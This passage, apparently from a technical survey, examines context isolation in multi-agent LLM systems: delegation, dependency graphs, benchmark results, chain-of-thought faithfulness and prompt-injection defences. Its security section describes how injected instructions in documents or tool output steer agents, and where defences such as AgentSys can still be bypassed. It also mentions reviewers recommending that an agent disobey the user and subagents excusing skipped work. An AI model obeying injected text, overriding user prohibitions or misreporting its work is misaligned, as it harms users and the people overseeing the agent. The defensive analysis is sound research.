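The RLM experiments can't show whether isolation itself helps, because their sub-calls also have shorter inputs. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a test to separate the effects of isolation and input length. They trained small six-layer models on arithmetic that keeps only the last digit of each result. To solve add(square(double(2)), 1), a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares 4 to get 16, keeps the 6, and adds 1 to get 7. Two models learned from the same worked solutions, but one read the full record of the computation so far and the other read only the subproblem it was solving.

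Standard learning theory suggests that the extra text should do little harm on problems like those in training. Suppose a learner picks the shortest rule that fits n training examples, and the correct rule takes L bits to describe. Then, except with probability δ, its error rate on new examples of the same kind is at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.7%. Yang and colleagues prove that a model reading the complete record can imitate the isolated one with a rule longer by only a constant factor, plus a fixed overhead. If that made the rule twice as long, the limit would rise to 1.4%. Consistent with this, the isolated model needed fewer examples in their measurements, but with enough data both became nearly perfect.

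On longer computations than any in training, the two came apart:

| Length of the worked solution, compared with the training limit | Model that reads only the subproblem | Model that reads the complete record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

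With ten possible digits, 9.7% is about what guessing would give. The isolated model lost accuracy only on the longest solutions, where some subproblems were longer than any it had trained on.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts. The complete record contains patterns that predict the answer during training but are not part of the correct rule, and a learner that prefers short rules will choose such a pattern if it is simpler. They prove that any rule over the complete record that is shorter than the shortest correct rule for the subproblem alone must depend on the surrounding text. Otherwise, it would also work on the subproblem alone, where no correct rule is that short. The model may therefore solve a subproblem inside a familiar record but fail when given the same subproblem alone.

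To check this, the researchers planted shortcuts in the training data. In one training set, a number returned deep inside the computation always equalled the final answer. When the test problems broke that link, the model with the complete record still copied the number 92.7% of the time and was right on only 7%. The isolated model, which couldn't see the number, scored 87.3%. Across six such shortcuts, the isolated model scored between 86% and 99.7%, and the other model never exceeded 15%.

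These are tiny models trained from scratch on artificial problems. A large model trained on a wide variety of text may not learn such crude shortcuts, though the 8-billion-parameter model also relied on a visible conclusion when it followed an uncorrected "Groceries is highest" note instead of doing the sum.

The theory also assumes that a subproblem's own text determines its answer. That is true of square(4) but not of "switch every function that writes local time to UTC", because the right way to do that depends on a sentence in the user's second message. When the assumption fails, hiding the parent's context removes information needed for the correct answer, and training on the brief alone cannot recover it.

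### Children that never see the original problem

*HERMES* (Li, Goswami and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and several universities, tests whether a parent can learn to write briefs that are complete enough. Every call is limited to a context of 8,000 tokens. The parent receives a problem, usually from a mathematics competition, and must delegate it in one or two rounds of up to three children each. The parent and six children can together use at most 56,000 tokens of context.

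A child sees only its task text. The parent's instructions state this limit and require "the complete problem or all relevant context" in each task, so the parent may copy out the whole problem. If the child notices that essential information is missing, it should say so in its short report instead of guessing. The parent can then write a better task in the second round.

Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did at least as well with Hermes as when they solved the problems alone. But the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small model, fell from 37.1% alone to 16.2% with delegation on 238 competition problems. The instructions forbid the parent from solving the problem itself, so a parent that writes poor tasks has few ways to recover.

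Li and colleagues then trained the small model in two stages, first on examples of successful delegation by the two larger models and later by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers.

| Qwen3-4B | Working alone, 8,000 tokens | Delegating |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.1% | 16.2% |
| Trained to solve problems alone | 40.4% | 16.5% |
| Trained to delegate | 36.4% | 47.3% |

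Training the model to solve problems alone hardly changed its accuracy when it delegated, but training it to delegate raised that accuracy by 31 points, to 47.3%, and left its ability to work alone about the same. The untrained model scored 41.8% when working in a single context of 56,000 tokens. The delegation-trained model's accuracy rose to 55.6% when its sub-calls could make sub-calls of their own, which it had not practised.

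It's unclear from the scores how much of this improvement came from better briefs, because the parent also learned which kind of help to request. After training, it split competition problems into parts much less often, and in the second round it often requested a check of the first answers. Competition problems are also easy to hand over, since a single paragraph usually contains everything a solver needs. Li and colleagues didn't test software projects, where the facts change as the work proceeds. On FrontierScience, a set of expert-level science questions, the trained model scored 24.1% when delegating, almost the same as the untrained model's 23.6% when working alone.

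## How the dependencies between subtasks set the cost of isolation

A parent can hand over a subtask more easily when the subtask needs less from the rest of the work. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) represent these dependencies as a graph in *When to Use Subagents* and use it to work out when a separate context saves anything.

### Steps, dependencies and bridge edges

Yuan and colleagues treat a run as a sequence of steps, each consisting of what the agent observes and what it then does. Let Q be the expected value of an action, given the history that the agent can read. Step t depends on an earlier step i if deleting step i from the history lowers that value by more than a threshold δ:

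Q(action t | history without step i) < Q(action t | full history) − δ

Each dependency is an arrow from the earlier step to the later one. The graph omits steps that no later step uses, so it is connected. A bridge edge is an arrow whose removal would split the graph in two.

Suppose an agent spends five steps finding out which time library a shop's code uses, then five steps rewriting the order page with it. If the rewrite needs only the library's name, learned in step 5, the edge from step 5 to step 6 is a bridge edge, because removing it would disconnect the two halves of the task. A child could then do the rewrite from a one-line brief. If the rewrite also needs a list of files from step 2, which steps 3 to 5 used as well, two edges connect the halves. Removing either one leaves the halves connected, so neither is a bridge edge.

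The definition misses some dependencies because it considers deleting only one step at a time. If the user has stated the rule about `billing/` twice, deleting either message leaves the other, so the graph shows no dependency on the rule, even though a child that receives neither message will break it.

### What ten steps cost

An agent rereads its context at every step, so it pays for each step's text again at every later step. For a subtask of T steps, the total context cost is

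C = Σᵢ c(xᵢ)(T − i) + Σₚ c(xₚ)(T − q + 1)

Here c(x) is the cost of keeping step x in the context. The first sum covers the subtask's own steps. The second covers steps brought in from other subtasks, where xₚ arrives at position q and stays until the end.

Take ten steps that cost 1 each. A single agent rereads nothing at the first step, one step at the second and nine at the tenth, which adds up to 45. If two agents do five steps each, each half costs 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. The rest of the cost depends on what the second half needs from the first:

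| What the second half needs | Cost of the two halves | Cost of what crosses over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One earlier step, from step 8 onwards | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| One earlier step, from the start | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Two earlier steps, from the start | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| All five earlier steps, from the start | 20 | 25 | 45 |

When the second half needs everything, the split saves nothing. That case has no bridge edge, so Yuan and colleagues would not split there. By this count, the total for a fork is always 45, because it copies all five steps whether or not the child needs them. Fetching on demand can lower the total to 23, because the child doesn't carry the earlier step until it needs it.

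The saving grows with the length of the job. The total is 4,950 for a single agent that takes 100 steps, but 1,275 for four agents that take 25 steps each, in a chain with one link between neighbours.

Yuan and colleagues prove that splitting at a bridge edge never raises the total. A single context keeps every step of the first part in view throughout the second part, while a split keeps only one. But the table also shows that splitting can lower the total without a bridge edge. If two links join the parts and the steps they start from are connected, neither link is a bridge edge, but splitting still cuts the total by a third, from 45 to 30.

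The proof assumes that someone knows the whole run in advance and that the agent never compresses its context. The formula measures the amount of text but not mistakes, so a child that never receives the rule about `billing/` scores better than one that does.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) includes a term for what a handoff loses. If a job has k steps in strict sequence and passes between agents h times, its cost is

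C = k·c_step + Σⱼ (c_comm + c_recon,j)

where the sum runs over the h handoffs, c_comm is the cost of the message, and c_recon is the loss when the next agent reconstructs what the previous one knew. One agent that fixes a bug in three steps pays 3c_step, while a relay of three agents pays for two messages and two reconstructions as well. The losses can compound, since each agent works from an account that is already incomplete. Splitting a strict sequence is therefore worthwhile only if a handoff brings in new observations or abilities.

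A similar trade-off applies to accuracy. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) separates errors on long documents into those caused by dependencies between chunks, by input length, and by merging partial answers. Splitting the document reduces the errors from length but introduces the other two kinds. Errors from length can grow faster than the length itself, so splitting can improve overall accuracy even when it loses some connections between chunks.

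### Predicting where to split

An agent has to guess the dependency graph before the run is over. Yuan and colleagues' system, SAIGE (Semantic-Aware Incremental Graph Evolution), estimates at each step which later work will use the result. If it expects only one such use and the link looks like a bridge edge, the parent starts a child for that work and waits. If the child fails, the parent adds a record of the failure to its history and tries again. Agents store their results when they finish, and other agents look them up only when needed.

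They compared SAIGE with a single agent and three other multi-agent methods, allowing at most four agents per task and no delegation by children. Terminal Bench 2.1 consists of command-line tasks, and NL2Repo asks for a whole Python library from a written specification. Deep Research Bench II scores research reports, and AgentIF-OneDay covers everyday tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the scores were:

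| Method | Terminal Bench 2.1 | NL2Repo | Deep Research Bench II | AgentIF-OneDay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.71 | 48.74 | 51.49 | 53.57 |
| TDAG | 71.49 | 47.37 | 54.43 | 59.94 |
| DynTaskMAS | 68.27 | 44.15 | 53.44 | 65.85 |
| Graph-of-Agents | 67.47 | 41.04 | 48.40 | 52.67 |
| SAIGE | 75.50 | 49.23 | 55.23 | 71.80 |

TDAG, DynTaskMAS and Graph-of-Agents all did worse than a single agent on the two coding benchmarks. On the research and everyday-task benchmarks, TDAG and DynTaskMAS did better than the single agent, while Graph-of-Agents did worse. SAIGE roughly matched the single agent on coding and had the best scores on the other two benchmarks. The results were similar with GPT-5.6 Luna, except that Graph-of-Agents beat the single agent by half a point on AgentIF-OneDay.

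Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the dependency graphs. In one Terminal Bench run they mapped, many steps depended on much earlier ones, while in one AgentIF-OneDay run most steps depended only on the steps just before them. These are single runs, but AgentIF-OneDay tasks averaged 2.82 bridge edges, enough to divide a task into about four parts. SAIGE's score on that benchmark peaked at a limit of four agents and fell to 64.02 at a limit of six.

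The token counts fit the theory less well. SAIGE used only 2% fewer input tokens than the single agent on AgentIF-OneDay and 5% more on Terminal Bench, where the other methods used 12% to 31% more. The formula assumes that the steps are the same whether they are done in one context or several, but a team takes extra steps to plan, explain and check. Anthropic reports that its multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks.

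These comparisons vary the whole method, including how it divides the task, what its prompts contain and how it retries, so they can't show how much of a gain or loss comes from context alone. The closest thing to a test of context is a version of SAIGE with retrieval switched off, which stopped agents from looking up each other's results as needed. Its score on AgentIF-OneDay fell from 71.80 to 66.22, and its input tokens rose by 28%. It still beat the single agent by almost 13 points, so retrieval accounts for less than a third of SAIGE's lead.

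A wrong guess about how subtasks depend on each other can stop a job. One Terminal Bench task is to compile the game Doom for an emulated processor. The emulator's memory layout determines the right compiler settings, but in one run the division of work omitted that dependency. The agent that built the game adjusted settings that were not the problem, the agent that tested it kept asking for another build, and neither had the information to end the loop.

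### Financial research and Minecraft recipes

A task can be hard without having many dependencies. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, financial analysis and crafting objects in Minecraft, had nearly equal complexity scores (0.41 and 0.42). Adding a coordinator and subagents raised average success in finance from 34.9% to 63.1% but lowered it in Minecraft from 56.8% to 28.2%. All four kinds of team did worse than a single agent in Minecraft.

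In the logs, a single agent making a diorite wall looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The recipe takes one look-up and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent was necessary. In finance, by contrast, separate agents can study the news, a company's official filings and its operations, and the coordinator needs only their findings.

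All the systems had the same total token budget, so every message between agents left fewer tokens for reasoning. That makes teams look worse than they would with a larger budget. But the budget can't be the whole explanation, because the multi-agent methods that Yuan and colleagues tested on Terminal Bench used more tokens than the single agent and still scored lower.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. That threshold doesn't seem to hold everywhere. On AgentIF-OneDay, the single agent scored 53.57 and SAIGE still gained 18 points. However, that benchmark gives partial credit, so its scores are not directly comparable with the 45% figure. The models in the Google study also date from 2025 or earlier.

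### Dividing work by the context it needs

Anthropic's advice to keep work that needs the same context in one agent leads to similar divisions without a graph. It lists some boundaries that usually work and some that don't:

| Usually a good place to divide | Usually a bad place to divide |
|---|---|
| Research on markets in Asia and research on markets in Europe | Planning, writing and testing the same feature |
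| A website's front end and back end, once their interface is fixed | Components that need constant back-and-forth |
| Building a program and running its tests from outside | Work in which agents must keep updating a shared understanding |

By this rule, an agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, though a separate agent can run them.

Anthropic recommends isolation most strongly when a subtask produces more than 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the parent, and it is clear what the child should extract. Its example is a customer-support agent that looks up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. A child can reduce the order history from more than 2,000 tokens to between 50 and 100. If the parent then takes 20 more steps, it avoids rereading at least 38,000 tokens.

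Fixing an interface in advance can reduce many dependencies to a few known ones. If the agents building the front end and back end agree on the format of every request, neither needs to know how the other's code works. In the Flappy Bird example, the agents making the bird and the background had no such agreement.

### Reading tasks and writing tasks

Days after Anthropic and Cognition published their conflicting advice, LangChain (2025), which makes software for building agents, pointed out that much of the difference came from the tasks. Anthropic's subagents mainly read, while Cognition's agents write code. When research subagents disagree, the parent can compare their reports, but coding subagents that disagree can produce code that doesn't fit together. Anthropic's research system also has a single agent write the final report.

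In terms of the graph, reading children mostly depend on the parent, while writing children also depend on each other.

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested three coding agents on 354 tasks, once with parallel subagents and once without, using the same model, prompt and time limit. Subagents raised token use by a factor of 1.41 to 3.31. On SWE-bench Verified, where each task is to fix one issue, Claude Code solved 83% of tasks without subagents and 59% with them, while Codex solved 71% either way. On LoopsBench, which has the longest tasks, all three agents passed more tests with subagents, by 4.3 points on average.

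Li and colleagues then read all the runs with subagents and labelled 804 coordination failures. Children writing to the same files or workspace at the same time accounted for 26.5% of them, and incomplete briefs for 2.9%. The figure for briefs probably understates omissions, as the MAST counts do, but collisions are clearly a large, separate problem.

Separate workspaces can keep agents' edits from colliding. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026), a manager prepares a working base for the project, and each agent edits its own copy. Agents may not edit certain shared files. If an agent's changes conflict with the main version, that agent has to resolve the conflict before the manager accepts the changes.

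But two pieces of code can merge cleanly and still not work together, for example when one calls a function that the other has changed. *AsynCodeBench* (2026) tests for this by listing in advance where one agent's code relies on another's, then checking those points each time the agents combine their work. An ordinary test at the end may show which component fails, but not that the cause was an outdated assumption about another component.

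In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) found a clear case of a dependency that nobody had assigned. To build an interpreter for the programming language Lua, a main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. A single agent working alone did better overall, and 76 tests passed only in its version. Of those, 69 needed two of the libraries to have access to the core's record of running functions, which neither the main agent nor its subagents had provided.

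On randomly chosen tasks, parallel subagents raised Codex's score by only 1 to 5 points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. How soon a team of agents outperformed a single agent depended partly on how the tests used the modules. On NL2Repo, where tests check modules separately, a team using GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47.2% of tests after five minutes, compared with 16.9% for a single agent. On ProgramBench, where tests run the whole program, the team had no early lead because no tests passed until the main agent had connected the parts.

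The team also scored slightly higher on NL2Repo, with 70.6% against 67.7%, although the three older methods that Yuan and colleagues tried had all reduced performance there. Codex's own subagents may coordinate better than those methods, but the result is evidence against treating all coding as too tightly connected to divide.

Some of the gain from using subagents does not come from separate contexts. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 8.8 points. A one-sentence instruction telling a single agent to study the original program and check its version against it raised the score by 6.7 points. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which works longer before it stops, subagents added only 2.8 points.

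Lyu and colleagues also tested a fresh context without dividing the work. They took programs that a single agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours. One agent continued in the old conversation, while another started with an empty one and cleared it every three hours. The fresh agent was ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons, although the final scores were usually close. Losing the conversation did little harm here, probably because the code, the notes and the manual held most of what the next session needed.

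### Subagents and skills

An agent can get specialised instructions without delegating. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts for one kind of job, such as scanning code for known vulnerabilities. The agent can load a skill into its own context and do the job itself, or it can start a subagent and give it only the skill's instructions and the inputs for the job.

*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence et al., 2026) compared subagents with skills loaded into one context on 64 long tasks. With the benchmark's original human-written skills, which rarely stated what a job needed or what it should produce, loading them into one context worked as well as subagents or better. Subagents did better with a new set of skills that gave step-by-step procedures and an explicit contract for inputs and outputs. In one such contract, the inputs are the path of a scanner's report, the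 required severity level and a list of columns, and the output is a list of records with eight named fields.

A contract like this specifies what information must pass between the parent and the sub-call, some of which a brief written in the moment may leave out. The experiment doesn't isolate the contract's effect, though, because the new skills also had different content. A model wrote them from successful runs on the same tasks, so the researchers already had evidence that the procedures could work, which a parent facing an unfamiliar task wouldn't have.

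Subagents used more tokens in total, but with the stronger models they shortened the longest single context on more than 80% of tasks. In the ten-step example, a single agent reads nine earlier steps at the last step, while after a split with one link no agent reads more than five. Shorter contexts suffer less from context rot, so isolation can improve accuracy even when the extra messages increase total token use.

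One context can also hold too many skills. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that a single agent with skills can come close to a team's performance with far fewer tokens, but chooses badly once the library is large and contains easily confused skills. Piriyakulkij and colleagues arranged their skills in a hierarchy, with general entries that lead to specific ones. In tests with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, the best results came when the main agent read the general entries in its own context, where it could compare them with the whole task, and handed each specific job to a subagent.

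## What context isolation does for safety, and what it hides

A builder may isolate a child call's context for safety, even at some loss of accuracy. Isolation can make a model's stated reasoning a better guide to how it reached its answer, keep hostile text away from the model that acts, and let a reviewer judge a piece of work without the author's assumptions. It can also keep out information that the child needs to behave well.

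### Sub-questions in separate contexts

Models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can check that reasoning for mistakes or bad intentions, but the check is of little use unless the reasoning is faithful, that is, unless it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes unfaithful reasoning as a shortcut, in which information goes straight from the prompt to the answer instead of through the written steps. A hint from the user can then change the answer without appearing in any step.

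Answering each step in its own context should partly block that shortcut, because a sub-call that never receives the hint can't follow it. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a model that had the same base as Claude 1.3. It used 1,200 questions from four question sets to compare ordinary chain of thought with two ways of using sub-questions. In one, the model wrote sub-questions and answered them all in one context. In the other, called factored decomposition, a separate call answered each sub-question, and the model then combined the answers.

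Suppose a model has to answer whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. Under factored decomposition, one call receives "When was the band The Shins formed?" and returns 1996, and another receives the same question about Paramore and returns 2004. Neither call's context indicates that the model will compare the dates.

| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
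|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

If an answer stays the same after someone corrupts the reasoning, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' test of this, most of the improvement over ordinary chain of thought came from the question-and-answer format, and separate contexts added only five points. Isolation mattered more when the prompt suggested a wrong answer. Sub-questions in one context made the model more suggestible than ordinary chain of thought did, while separate contexts cut the loss in accuracy to 9.2 points. When the bias was subtler, with "A" as the correct choice in every worked example, all three methods resisted it about equally well.

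Separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with chain of thought. When the prompt contained a wrong suggestion, however, they were more accurate, at about 73% against 65%. Some of the accuracy was lost because the model sometimes wrote a sub-question that a call couldn't answer without more context, then asked it again instead of rewording it.

The experiment covered only one model, now very old. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method on three recent open models, using 100 questions that invite social stereotypes. In one, two women sit on a conference panel, one in a wheelchair and one with blonde hair, and the model must say which knew her material. The researchers changed one detail at a time to measure its effect on the answer, then correlated the effects with how often the model's explanations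 credited each detail. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.825 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.781 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 | 0.717 |

All three models improved, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the gains could be due to chance. A second measure was how much an explanation helps another model predict the answers to altered questions. On that measure, the two Qwen models improved slightly and Gemma got worse. The newer evidence for this benefit is therefore much weaker than the 2023 result.

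Luo and colleagues note that the method leaves a gap because the model still reads the full question when it chooses the sub-questions, so a hidden influence can shape what it asks. Their own remedy is to ask the question once, delete every detail that the model's explanation didn't credit, and ask again in a new context. For Qwen3.5-27B, this cut the number of hidden influences from 12 to 6, while separate sub-questions alone didn't reduce it. Using both methods together gave the highest correlations for the two Qwen models, 0.890 and 0.843.

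This is a curated handoff in which the model's first explanation determines what gets passed on. It suits a hiring decision, where the details the model doesn't credit are often ones that shouldn't count, such as a candidate's gender. It would suit the timestamp job less well, because if the first explanation left out the rule about `billing/`, the software would delete that rule.

### A reader that cannot act

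A hint from a user is usually innocent, but in a prompt injection an attacker puts instructions into text that a model will read, such as a web page or a file. More capable models aren't necessarily safer. *AgentSentry* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Max completed 85.57% of its tasks when not under attack, the best result among the models tested, but one family of attacks succeeded against it 60.71% of the time.

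An injection does more damage if it stays in the context. In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied undefended runs with four rounds of tool calls. Attacks that entered in the first round succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and 0% in the fourth. They attribute the decline to the agent rereading the hostile text at every later decision, although a late attack also has fewer steps left in which to act.

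*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that attacks will sometimes fool the model. Its rule is that once a model has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. Three of its six patterns do this by dividing work between contexts.

In the map-reduce pattern, a separate call reads each document and returns an answer in a restricted form. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one agent reads every file, instructions in a hostile file can make it send other documents to a stranger. If a separate call reads each file and can return only "true" or "false", the worst those instructions can do is cause the hostile file to be counted as an invoice.

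The dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, handles answers that don't fit into "true" or "false". A privileged model reads the user's request and decides which tools to use. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. If the job needs an email address from a document, the quarantined model finds it and ordinary software stores it in a variable. The privileged model then writes an instruction to send a message to the address in that variable, without seeing the address itself, and the software fills it in when sending.

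In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes the whole program before any model reads untrusted data. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) works this way. For the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", the program would read the calendar, have a quarantined model format the entries, and email the result to the boss's address, which is already in the program. A hostile calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient.

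Fixing the sequence of actions doesn't protect the data that passes through them. Injected text can still change what an email says. A hostile document could make a quarantined model pick out the attacker's address instead of the right one, and the privileged model would use that address without seeing it. CaMeL also checks data against security policies before returning it to the planner, but someone has to write a policy that covers the case.

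These designs come much closer to low-bandwidth HCH than ordinary subagents do. The privileged model can pass a variable along unread, as the root of an RLM can, but unlike the root, it can't print the variable's contents. A parent that checks 20 files for invoices, with "true" or "false" for each, receives 20 bits. That allows about a million possible combinations, well within the 100 million inputs that Christiano felt fairly safe with. An ordinary subagent usually has tools it can use as soon as it has read a hostile page, and it sends its parent a report in free text.

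But the designs protect only the model that acts. Christiano wanted no node to read anything that could corrupt it, whereas a quarantined model reads whole documents and may well be corrupted, though the system is built so that this does little harm. The privileged model also reads the user's whole request, which may include hostile text pasted from a website. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a separate pattern for that problem, in which the software deletes the user's prompt from the context once the model has turned it into, say, a database query.

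### The price in finished tasks

Wen and colleagues measured what such defences cost on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and 629 attacks on them. They also tested AgentSys, a less restrictive design of their own, which handles each tool call as follows:

1. The parent declares what form of answer it will accept, such as a list of names and email addresses, before anyone has seen the tool's output.
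2. The tool runs, and a child reads the output and fills in the form. The child doesn't receive the user's request or the parent's history.
3. If the child wants to use another tool that could change something, a validator model has to approve. The validator reads the user's initial request and a list of the calls so far, but never any tool output.
4. If the validator refuses, a sanitizer deletes anything in the output that looks like an instruction, and the child tries again.
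5. The parent receives the completed form and never sees the original output.

All the results below are for GPT-4o-mini.

| Design | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| IsolateGPT | 6.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0% |
| AgentSys, complete | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| AgentSys, isolation only | 56.1% | 52.6% | 2.2% |
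| AgentSys, validator and sanitizer only | 62.5% | 50.2% | 8.6% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as an undefended agent. IsolateGPT, which puts each application in its own sandbox, completed hardly any. These results come from a competing system's developers, who reproduced both systems with GPT-4o-mini, a small model even when it was new. A more capable model is probably much better at writing a complete program before it sees any data, so the gap between CaMeL and an undefended agent is likely to be smaller with the models of late 2026.

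Isolation alone cut successful attacks from 30.7% to 2.2% but lowered task success by about seven points. Adding the validator and the sanitizer restored the lost task success and reduced successful attacks further. Without isolation, the same two checks let through almost four times as many attacks as isolation alone.

The column for tasks under attack needs careful reading because, as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out, some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information that the task requires. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injected text has replaced the contents of the bill. The agent cannot complete that task under any defence, so the results without an attack are a better measure of how much a defence reduces task completion.

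AgentSys is also less secure in principle than its 0.8% attack success rate suggests. A field for a person's name can contain a hostile sentence instead, because the software checks only that the answer is valid JSON, a standard data format. The validator doesn't check the parent's own tool calls, so it wouldn't stop a parent that obeyed such a sentence. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.78% chance of success, 100 attempts would give the attacker a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. CaMeL resists repeated attempts because its structure gives hostile text no way to determine the next action.

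The same structure rules out some useful work. An agent that fixes its plan in advance can't follow up on something unexpected in a file. Coding agents do this routinely, because error messages and documentation determine their next step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limit and design for agents with narrower jobs, because they doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees.

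### Reviewers without the author's history

Anthropic argues that fresh reviewers help because they don't inherit the author's assumptions, which applies even when nobody is attacking the system. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tried to measure how much difference this makes. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The reviewers differed in what they could read. The F1 score in the last column combines the two columns before it.

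| What the reviewer could read | Findings that were real errors | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the finished work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| The work and the original prompt | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| The full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| The full history and its own first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper reported that the fresh reviewer beat all three alternatives. Song then rechecked the records and found that one run had entries that might not have been real model output, and that the fresh reviewer had come first in only one of the three runs. The revised version claims only that a fresh review beats a second review in the same session, and that comparison is also flawed because the two reviews were in different languages. A single review with the full history did about as well as a fresh one.

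The fresh reviewer's disadvantage may also be larger in practice than in this test. Most of the planted errors were faults in the work itself, such as bugs, contradictions and wrong numbers. A reviewer can spot these without knowing what the user wanted, so the test barely measured the benefit of that knowledge.

A reviewer's instructions may matter more than what it has read. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models given an ordinary review prompt found 12.1% of 145 known errors in manuscripts. They found 22.2% when instructed to verify the content. Every reviewer in the experiment still missed more than 70% of the errors, and with the ordinary prompt, neither model noticed any case where the text had reversed a trend.

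Song cites Tsui's study of 14 open models, which found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output but do correct the same errors when they appear as someone else's text. A parent could get some of that benefit by presenting the work under review as external input, without starting a new context.

The figures from commercial use sound better but come without a comparison. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) summarises "Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working", a post by Walden Yan that Cognition published on 22 April 2026. According to the summary, Devin Review finds an average of two bugs in each pull request (a set of code changes submitted for approval) that Devin writes. About 58% of the bugs are severe, including logic errors and security vulnerabilities, or roughly 1.2 per pull request.

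The coding agent and the reviewer deliberately share no context beforehand. The reviewer starts from the changed lines and reads whatever other code it needs. Cognition says this works because the reviewer's shorter context reduces context rot, and because the reviewer has to work out what the code does without being told what it should do. The reviewer can therefore question a decision that the coding agent accepted because the user had asked for it, such as an insecure way of storing data.

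Finding two bugs per pull request shows that a second review is useful. We can't tell whether the reviewer needs a fresh context without knowing how many bugs a reviewer with Devin's full history would have found in the same code. The summary also gives no figure for false alarms. According to the summary, Devin and the reviewer often go through several rounds and find new bugs in each, so a single fresh review evidently misses some.

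According to a lecture from UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a second agent is worth paying for when the probability that it finds something the first agent missed, multiplied by the cost of missing it, is at least the cost of the review. A 5% chance of catching a $2,000 mistake justifies spending up to $100 on a review. If the second agent reads the same account of the work and does the same job as the first, its chance of finding something new approaches zero.

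### Prohibitions that don't reach the child

A reviewer that can question the user's instructions can also recommend breaking them. It might suggest replacing a library the user insisted on, or tidying up code the user wanted left alone. ZenML reports that Devin has to filter the reviewer's findings against what the user asked for, so that it doesn't disobey the user or do work outside the task. This filtering matters more when Devin's Autofix setting is on, because Devin can then write and apply fixes for review comments automatically, according to Cognition.

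This arrangement works because the agent that makes the changes has read the user's instructions. With delegation, the child often makes the changes while only the parent has read what the user forbade, as with `billing/`. In AgentSys, children never see the user's request. That is harmless when a child only copies names into a form, but for anything more consequential AgentSys relies on the validator, which receives only the user's *initial* request. The shop's owner gave the rule about `billing/` in the second message, so a validator that followed this design exactly would approve the edit. Giving the validator all of the user's messages would fix this without adding much text, since they are usually a tiny part of an agent's context.

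Even when a parent has a prohibition in its context, it must still state it accurately in the brief. The blog post *I told a sub agent to check before committing* (2026) describes a brief for an agent that had to process several hundred files but leave one carefully edited file alone. The brief called that file "out of scope", and an automatic check meant to catch agents excusing skipped work with vague language flagged the phrase and blocked the job. This mistake was easy to notice, but if the agent had misread the rule, it could have finished the work before anyone saw.

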